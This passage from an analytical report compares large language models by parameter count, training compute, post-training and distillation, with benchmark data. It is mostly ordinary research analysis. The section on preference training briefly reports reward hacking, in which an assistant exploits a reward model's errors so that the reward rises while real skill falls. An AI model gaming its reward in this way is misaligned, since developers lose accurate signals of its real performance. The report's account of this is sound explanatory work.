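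Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Chinese scientists had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters. The Decoder wrote more cautiously that BaGuaLu could soon be used to train models on that scale. Even Ding and Xiao are inconsistent, writing in their text that researchers trained a 174-trillion-parameter model but listing 14.5 trillion in their table, with the note "able to train up to 174T".

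The table is almost certainly right. The BaGuaLu team itself claimed only a "capability" at 174 trillion, and nobody seems to have published test results for a model of that size, or said how much text it learned from. Tang told Smith about what was probably an early run of the same work:

- The team had trained a 100-trillion-parameter model in June 2021.
- It had not trained the model to convergence, the point where the loss stops improving.
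- The purpose was to prove "that we have the ability to do that".

The largest configuration therefore showed that the software and the supercomputer could handle a model of that size. This was a real engineering result, and an analyst can learn something about Chinese supercomputing from it. But a model that has been trained only briefly can't do much, however many parameters it has.

### PanGu-α

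Unlike sparse models, Huawei's PanGu-α (April 2021) is dense, so it uses all 207 billion of its parameters for each token. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (*PanGu-α*, 2021) trained it on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, using 2,048 at first and 1,024 later, when they wanted the others for different experiments. They built a 1.1-terabyte Chinese training set from about 80 terabytes of raw data.

Zeng and colleagues described their PanGu-α models as "still under-trained", since the loss was still falling when they stopped. Estimates of the amount of training conflict. Ding and Xiao give 40 billion tokens. But Zeng and colleagues list 260,000 training steps with batches of 2,048 and then 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to about 409 billion tokens. Their figures for how many times the model went through each source of text give about 318 billion. If either of these totals is right, PanGu-α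 had about as much training text as GPT-3, and 40 billion is far too low.

It is unclear which token total is correct, but PanGu-α was undertrained either way. A dense model of its size needs about 4 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, and PanGu-α was trained on between 1 and 10 per cent of that.

Huawei trained its model in three sizes but ran the standard Chinese language tests only on the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version scored about 3 points higher on average, although it was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the 200-billion-parameter version, Zeng and colleagues reported a lower perplexity (15.59, against 17.69 for the middle size) and printed samples of its writing. They considered about 90 per cent of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. The paper's abstract leads with 200 billion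 parameters and then reports "superior capabilities" on tasks, so a reader could easily assume that the test scores came from the largest version.

### How the giants compare with GPT-3

Ding and Xiao's table of training compute is a common starting point for this comparison, but several entries are wrong or doubtful:

- For Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the table gives 4.2 × 10²² operations. Their text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, which is about 3.1 × 10²³, or more than seven times as much. (One petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.)
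- For GLM-130B, a later Tsinghua model, they count 96 chips. Tsinghua KEG used 96 servers with eight chips each.
- M6-T and M6-10T have the same entry, 5.5 × 10²¹, although they were very different runs. Neither Alibaba paper gives a total.

The table below therefore uses the developers' own figures where they exist. The estimates for the two Alibaba models apply the rule of 6 to the active parameters and token counts above. Lin and colleagues divided the experts in each layer of M6-10T into 80 groups, and the active count assumes that each token visits one expert per group. The GPT-3 figures are from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The table includes Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese server maker Inspur, because not every giant Chinese model was trained with little compute. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) puts its training at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, against 3,640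 for GPT-3.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Published tests at full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 207 billion | 40 billion (Ding and Xiao) or 318–409 billion (from Huawei's settings) | 0.7 × 10²³ or 4–5 × 10²³ | Perplexity, writing samples |
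| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 246 billion | 180 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ | Chinese language tasks |
| M6-T | 1.0 trillion | about 1.2 billion | at most 17 billion | about 10²⁰ | Training perplexity |
| WuDao 2.0 (largest) | 1.75 trillion | about 5 billion | not published | not published | None |
| M6-10T | 10 trillion | at most 79 billion | at most 9 billion | about 4 × 10²¹ | Perplexity |
| BaGuaLu | 14.5 trillion | not published | not published | not published | None |

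M6-10T had about 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3. By Ding and Xiao's estimate of 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, it had about one fifty-seventh of the training compute, so GPT-3 received roughly 3,300 times as much training compute per parameter. The table's estimate is a little lower, which suggests that their figure is about right for M6-10T, though it looks far too high for M6-T.

The hardware sets an upper limit that doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion low-precision operations per second, so 512 of them running at full speed for ten days would do about 5.5 × 10²² operations. That is less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute, and no real training run comes close to keeping its chips at full speed.

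Ranking these models by total parameters would put BaGuaLu and M6-10T at the top, but Yuan 1.0 and GPT-3 used far more training compute than either Alibaba model. PanGu-α's compute was either close to that of Yuan 1.0 and GPT-3 or far below it, depending on which token count is right.

### What the researchers said about size

BAAI's leaders believed in scale. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, said that big models and big computing were the way to artificial general intelligence. The people who built the models tended to be more cautious in their technical work, and most of the doubts above come from their papers.

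Smith asked Tang how meaningful the parameter count was. Tang described the image tests against DALL-E but didn't defend the number. Tang planned to build larger models but said that this was "not urgent", and that it mattered more to develop applications with the project's more than 30 partner companies. Tang also said that China was still learning from American and European experts, and that ending collaboration with the United States would delay Chinese research, "because we do not have powerful chips".

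In October 2021, Wu and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested whether a mixture-of-experts model could do new tasks from a few examples or none, as GPT-3 could. Developers were still pretraining these models and then training them further on each specific task. So newspapers were comparing WuDao, a mixture-of-experts model, with GPT-3, whose main strength no model of WuDao's type had yet shown.

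### What the teams built next

These projects were more than publicity. They produced useful software, such as FastMoE, Tsinghua's open-source code for training mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's engineers cut the time per training step for a 78-billion-parameter model from 89 seconds to 45 by moving only half of its layers into slower memory. Techniques like these matter most to developers who are short of chips.

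GLM-130B, from the team that had built WuDao, is the clearest example of what came next. In December 2021 the team decided to train a dense model with 130 billion parameters, less than a thirteenth of WuDao's total. Tsinghua KEG describes months of hardware failures, unstable training and bugs, which the team overcame with help from a Tsinghua systems group whose members had also worked on BaGuaLu. The team had underestimated how much harder it is to train a 100-billion-parameter model well than a 10-billion-parameter one. Zhipu, a start-up, eventually paid for the computing, and the main run took about two months.

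By July 2022 GLM-130B had trained on over 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly what GPT-3 took. GLM-130B scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, about a point above GPT-3, and 80.2 per cent on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against GPT-3's 76.2. It also beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model twice its size, on a set of Chinese tests. WuDao 2.0 never had evidence of this kind, and anyone could download GLM-130B and check its results.

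GLM-130B performed about as well as a two-year-old American model, so it did not prove that China had caught up. But it was a much better sign of the team's abilities than the earlier count of 1.75 trillion parameters. The team cited the Chinchilla results and said the model needed about ten times as much training text. The team still hoped to extend GLM-130B to trillions of parameters by using a mixture of experts. Zhipu went on to develop the GLM series and is now one of the Chinese companies with trillion-parameter models.

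Several of the M6 researchers, including Junyang Lin and An Yang, went on to build Alibaba's Qwen models. At Huawei, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *PanGu-Σ* by starting from PanGu-α's parameters and adding experts to reach 1.085 trillion. They trained it on 329 billion tokens, about 20 times the most that could have been used to train M6-T, and reported the best results to date on a range of Chinese language tasks without training it specifically for them.

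## How far can a model improve without growing?

Huawei built PanGu-Σ by adding parameters to PanGu-α, but since late 2024 developers have also made large gains by training a model further without adding any. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which it made from the same pretrained model, with the same architecture and parameter counts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, V3 solved 39 per cent of the problems and R1 solved 80 per cent. The difference comes from post-training, which, among other things, taught R1 to write much longer answers.

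### What happens in post-training

A pretrained model, or base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write three more questions in the same style. Developers usually start by fixing this with instruction tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. This works well for tone and format, but the model can only imitate the answers it sees. Human answers also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that produced them.

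Training on preferences goes beyond imitation. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high-scoring answers. But the reward model makes mistakes, and the assistant learns to exploit them. In one DeepSeek run of about 700 steps, the reward kept rising while the assistant got worse at programming contests.

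Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids most of this problem, because a simple program can mark the answers. DeepSeek's version works as follows:

1. The developer picks a question with a known answer, or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes 16 answers.
3. A program checks whether each answer is right and follows the required format.
4. The algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

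An answer counts as better if its reward is above the average for the group of 16. Its advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some hard problems by luck.

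### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and in a version for *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They began with R1-Zero, an experiment in which they skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. Over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

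Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, although nobody had given it examples of how to reason. The word "wait" rarely appeared early in training but became common after about step 8,000. Answer length and scores both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. To make R1, the team went back to the base model and alternated between methods, in four stages that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out:

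- Instruction tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
- Instruction tuning on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers.
- Reinforcement learning on all kinds of request, with preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit the exploitation described above.

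The table gives scores from the supplement to the *Nature* paper. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified tests whether the model can fix real software, IF-Eval tests whether it follows formatting instructions, and C-SimpleQA contains questions in Chinese about obscure facts. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

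| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| C-SimpleQA | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |

The gains closely track the amount of training in each area. They are large in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check answers quickly, and modest in software engineering, where testing an answer takes so long that the team did little reinforcement learning. R1 scored slightly lower than V3 on a test of obscure Chinese facts, but somewhat higher on the English version (30.1 against 24.9 per cent). Li's method of estimating a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts relies on the premise that such knowledge depends more on parameters than on training technique,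 and these results mostly fit that premise.

The model may have seen the AIME 2024 problems during pretraining. DeepSeek filtered out text that matched test questions but admits that the filter can't catch paraphrases, so it also tested the models on the 2025 contest, which took place after training. V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems, human contestants 6.2 and R1 11.3, so memorised problems can't explain most of the gain.

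The post-training was cheap. According to the supplement, it took 147,000 hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of that, R1 itself for $82,000 and the creation of training examples for $10,000. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours, or about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), so R1 added only about 5 per cent to the cost. But nobody could build R1 from scratch for $294,000, because that figure leaves out V3, the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, the approaches that failed and the staff.

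The $294,000 figure also understates how much size mattered. The team had first tried the same reinforcement learning on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began repeating themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22 per cent on AIME against 8 per cent for its instruction-tuned version. A base model seems to need a certain amount of ability before this kind of training works, and a general-purpose model needs a fair number of parameters to reach that level.

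### Why longer answers score higher

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can use on a hard question it has to answer at once. If it writes out its working first, it can use more computation, build on earlier tokens, and try another approach when it detects an error.

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8 per cent and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with under 7,000 on the easy ones and over 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 24.7 per cent and wrote an average of 711 tokens. The two models differ in many other ways, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the whole gap.

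Generating more tokens doesn't help much unless the model has learned to use them. GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this only to 13.4 per cent, because no attempt could correct another. The same procedure raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent.

Reasoning moves part of the computation from training to use. At two operations per active parameter per token, R1 needs about 650 trillion operations for an average problem from that set. A country short of chips may be able to train such a model but not let it reason at full length for many users, so an analyst needs to know how many tokens a model used to get its score.

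### GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". OpenAI did not publish a parameter count, but the price suggested a very large model. GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the reasoning model o1 and $10 for GPT-4o (Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025).

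GPT-4.5 had more pretraining than any earlier OpenAI model but did not reason before answering. OpenAI had released o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason, four weeks earlier. The table shows OpenAI's own scores, in percentages. SWE-Lancer consists of paid freelance programming jobs, MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, and SimpleQA asks for obscure facts.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
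|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so the extra pretraining helped. It was also far ahead of o3-mini on facts and freelance programming. But the smaller o3-mini scored higher on science and much higher on mathematics. An analyst who knew only that GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model would have predicted the wrong leader on half of these tests.

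*OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI introduced the GPT-4.1 family and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. It also scheduled the recently launched GPT-4.5, its largest and most expensive model, for removal. When it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI predicted that pretraining and reasoning would complement each other, and its later flagship models combine them.

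### Progress before and after reasoning models

The same shift is visible across the industry. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted separate trend lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

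DeepSeek released V3 and R1 25 days apart, but V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gap is slightly more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3, each with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 and the ordinary one 139.0, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, below o3-mini's 141.5.

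The change in slope doesn't prove that reasoning caused all of the acceleration. The largest models were growing again in the same period, and developers were spending more compute on almost everything. The trend lines are also based on only 10 and 13 models. But an April 2026 report by Epoch AI found similar breaks in some other measures of capability, and the comparisons at fixed size show that post-training alone can produce jumps of this kind.

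It is less clear how long this can go on. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that in early 2025 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to keep increasing their reinforcement learning compute at the then-current rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. The index showed no sign of slowing up to June 2026.

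### How distillation works

A developer can also improve a model by distilling a better one. The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one the student. The steps are:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by checking the mathematics or running the code.
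4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, exactly as in instruction tuning.

DeepSeek did this openly. With R1 as the teacher, it trained six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on 800,000 examples. It also showed how much distillation saves by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, once with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and once by distillation. The reinforcement-learning version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and the distilled version scored 72.6. The distilled version also scored higher on GPQA (62.1 against 55.0) and on a test of contest programming (57.2 against 40.2).

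Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the student model trains only on good answers, while R1-Zero had to generate millions of answers, many of them wrong, to find which methods work. Distillation also needs no experts to write examples. Generating R1's training examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, a twentieth of what R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took.

A distilled model's performance still depends on its size. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models scored 28.9 per cent on the AIME mathematics test with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5 with 7 billion and 69.7 with 14 billion. Distillation can also improve some skills more than others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but it scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA against GPT-4o's 49.9, and about half of GPT-4o's score on contest programming. Judged on AIME alone, it would appear to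 match a leading American model of 2024.

### The dispute over Chinese models

Distillation is a normal way to make cheap versions of one's own models. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers replied in their paper that they had pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

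Outsiders can't check this, since DeepSeek hasn't published the data. The team did offer some evidence that its method works without a teacher. It ran the reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model mentioned above, which can't have learned reasoning from o1 because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. After the training, the model scored 22 per cent, nearly triple the score of its ordinary counterpart but far below R1's 80. The experiment therefore shows that the method works, but it doesn't show that R1 gained nothing from OpenAI's models.

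In 2026 the accusations became more specific:

- In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks this down into over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.
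- In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to harvest its models' outputs.
- In April the White House warned of distillation on an "industrial scale", as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports.
- In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, reported Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.
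- In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Beijing rejected the accusations as baseless and called the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers outside the Chinese government also doubted the claims about Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

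The public evidence comes almost entirely from the accusers. Anthropic and OpenAI can see who used their services, but they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. If Anthropic's figures are right, the volumes are large enough to matter. DeepSeek trained its six student models on 800,000 examples, and Moonshot's alleged total is more than four times that many exchanges. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are far fewer, though Bengio and colleagues cite strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and a developer might query a rival's model simply to compare it with its own.

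The release dates limit what the accusation against Kimi K3 could cover. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That is probably too short a time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but it leaves enough time for post-training. R1's reinforcement learning runs, for example, took about 80 hours on 512 chips. If the accusation is true, it most likely concerns the last stages of Kimi K3's training, and Moonshot would still have built the large base model itself.

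Kimi K3 offers some indirect evidence. It comes close to the leading American models on general benchmarks but trails them badly on cyberattack tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this pattern. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about hacking, so any data harvested from Claude would contain few answers to them. The American models ran the cyber tests with their safeguards off, so their scores reflect skills that a distiller could hardly have reached through the public service.

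This is a hypothesis, and a simpler explanation is that Moonshot may have done little reinforcement learning on hacking. V3 and R1 show that a model improves most where its developer does the most reinforcement learning. If distillation is the cause, Kimi K3 should also be weak in other areas that Claude's filters block, but not in equally hard areas that they leave open. If Moonshot's priorities are the cause, there is no reason to expect the weaknesses to match Claude's filters.

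### What this means for analysts

Two models with the same parameter count can be more than a year of progress apart, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters. An analyst therefore needs to know how the developer post-trained a model and how long the model was allowed to reason or, failing that, how it scored on tests run under stated conditions.

When a model may have been distilled from another, its test scores measure what it can do, not what its developer could have done alone. Someone worried about hackers using Kimi K3 should care about the model's abilities, wherever they came from. Someone asking whether China could keep pace if American companies cut off access to their models should discount a distilled model's scores, because distillation requires access to a teacher model. DeepSeek's researchers similarly wrote that going beyond existing abilities may still require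 stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

It isn't clear how big the discount should be. Neaher compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass a test, which would mean that the scores overstate even the model's abilities. But the knowledge has moved in both directions. A researcher quoted by Scientific American thought R1 might have inspired almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models. One of DeepSeek's distilled models started as a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in the United States, then learned its reasoning from a Chinese model, so its scores can't be credited to either country alone.

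Access restrictions may eventually provide a better test of how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If American companies block large-scale harvesting of their models' outputs and Chinese models then fall further behind, that reliance was probably heavy. If the gap stays about the same, Chinese developers could probably have done most of the work themselves.

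## How well does size predict capability among current models?

Across many models from many developers, larger ones still tend to score higher, so size gives an analyst some information about capability. How much depends on what the test measures and how far apart the models are in size. Models of the same size can still differ greatly in ability, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do.

### The evidence that larger models do better

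In November 2026, *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida) tested 12 recent models on 321 questions from Japanese certification exams for accountants, tax advisers, financial planners and bank staff. The exams took place between May and August 2026, so the models probably hadn't trained on the answers, although most of the developers don't say when their training data ends. Among the nine models that are open-weight and have public parameter counts, scores tended to rise with total parameter count, with a correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight line and 0 no linear relationship).

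The correlation of 0.82 means that size accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation in scores (0.82² ≈ 0.67). But the sample is only nine models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.96. The models also aren't independent, since Moonshot made three of them and Xiaomi made two. The two highest scores belong to Kimi K3 and its update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which both have 2.8 trillion parameters, so this pair probably produces much of the correlation.

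Larger samples show the same pattern. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested how well models could operate particle-physics simulation software. Across 34 models with published sizes, from 0.27 billion to 675 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and score (which compares only their orderings) was 0.737.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on short stories in which somebody moves an object, sometimes while its owner is out of the room, and measured where each model expected the owner to look for it. In a regression of accuracy on parameter count, number of training tokens and whether the developer had instruction-tuned the model, only parameter count had a statistically significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy.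 But the three factors together explained only 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and the best score (74.5 per cent, against 82.7 for people) came from a model with 13 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest.

### What extra parameters add

Size most plausibly predicts how many facts a model can store. For example, a model has to memorise the year a small museum opened. If the plausible range is 500 years, the answer takes about 9 bits of information, because 2⁹ is 512. Experiments that Li cites suggest that a language model stores between 2 and 3.6 bits of facts per parameter, so one date takes up at least 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. Skill at algebra is different, since a model that has learned a method can reuse it on any number of problems.

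Famous facts appear so often in training text that even small models learn them, but only large models can also store rare ones. On Li's test of obscure facts, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and size explained 91 per cent of the variation in scores among 93 open-weight models.

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total parameter count predicted factual knowledge better than the active count, explaining 67 per cent of the variation against 41 per cent. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those not used for a given token. So although the total is a poor guide to training compute, it is the better count for estimating a model's factual knowledge.

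The Japanese exam results fit this explanation. Most wrong answers came from a missing or misremembered rule, and pure calculation errors were rare. Typically, a model could state the purpose of a law but not list its requirements. When Sugiura and colleagues let the models use a computer terminal and the web, every model improved, and those that had known least generally gained most:

| Model | Total parameters | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
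|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 79.9 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about 0.5 trillion | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 58.2 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 57.7 | 87.6 |

With tools, the DeepSeek model caught up with one more than five times its size, and GLM-5.3-Flash overtook two models with about three times as many parameters. Much of the advantage of size therefore disappears once a model can look things up, as it usually can in professional work. Stored knowledge still seems to help a little. The ranking of all 12 models was similar with and without tools, and Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model with more stored knowledge is better at deciding what to look up.

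Size predicts scores less well on tests that call for more reasoning. Li collected developers' published scores for models of known size. Size explained 90 per cent of the variation on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, 71 per cent on MMLU and 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The SimpleQA figure comes from only 10 models and the other two from 30 each.

### Models that break the pattern

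Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, so the two have the same parameter count. K3.1 Pro scored 83.4 per cent on the Japanese exams, 3.5 points more than K3, and cost about 43 per cent less per question. K3's score varied by a couple of points from run to run, so the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger. The measured gain is much smaller than the gap between V3 and R1 in mathematics, probably because post-training adds little to a model's stock of facts.

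The results for K3.1 Pro also depend heavily on the subject. Moonshot reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 per cent to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming work. Astra scored 10 points higher on the Japanese exams. Comparing the two models' sizes could not predict both results.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a bigger exception. Without tools it scored 73.1 per cent, while three models with about twice as many parameters scored between 58 and 62. It came out six months after Kimi K2.6, which may explain its lead over that model, but Mistral Large 4 came out in the same month as Flash. Some of the larger models also did badly for a reason unrelated to knowledge. Mistral Large 4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro sometimes reasoned until they reached the 131,072-token limit and never gave an answer.

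In the particle-physics study, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B scored 0.815 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.336. Part of the gap comes from formatting. Twenty of the 28 tasks required an answer in a fixed, machine-readable structure. Singh and Vempati looked more closely at five of these, and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus gave an answer with no readable structure in three of them.

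Singh and Vempati's main result was that the form of a request could matter more than the size of the model. They gave 42 model set-ups the same five tasks in two forms. In the first, the model had to write the software's own commands. In the second, it filled in named fields, which an ordinary program turned into commands. Set-ups with fewer than 50 billion parameters completed 2 of 125 tasks in the first form and 81 of 125 in the second. The other set-ups, which were larger or of undisclosed size, completed only 19 of 85 when writing commands. The strict marking exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it rejected commands wrapped in formatting marks. But in a subset that Singh and Vempati re-marked under equal rules, the version with named fields still had more than six times as many passes.

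The literary test shows how guessed sizes can create a correlation. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, and experts marked the answers. Fourteen of the models had published sizes, and the paper used estimates for the other three (Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol). Across all 17, size and average score had a statistically significant correlation of 0.56. Without those three models, size had no significant correlation with any measure of answer quality. The three also had the highest scores, so the overall correlation depended on their assumed sizes.

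The test could easily miss a moderate effect of size on literary analysis, because with 14 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to count as significant. Two of the 14 were base models with no post-training, and both scored under 3 per cent, although one had 14 billion parameters and the other 671 billion. After post-training, the smaller model scored 34.9 per cent, about 13 times the larger base model's score. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 51.1 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 20 times as large, scored 49.1. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model's knowledge of language usable.

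### Why a strong correlation says little about two rivals

The table collects these results. The last column uses the measure each study reported, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Source | What the test covers | Models of known size | Link between size and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Obscure facts | 93 | 91% of variation explained |
| Li | GPQA Diamond (developers' scores) | 30 | 52% of variation explained |
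| Sugiura and colleagues | Japanese finance | 9 | Correlation 0.82 (67% explained) |
| Trott and colleagues | Beliefs of characters in stories | 41 | 44% explained, together with two other factors |
| Singh and Vempati | Particle-physics software | 34 | Rank correlation 0.737 |
| Foster and colleagues | Literature and linguistics | 14 | Not significant |

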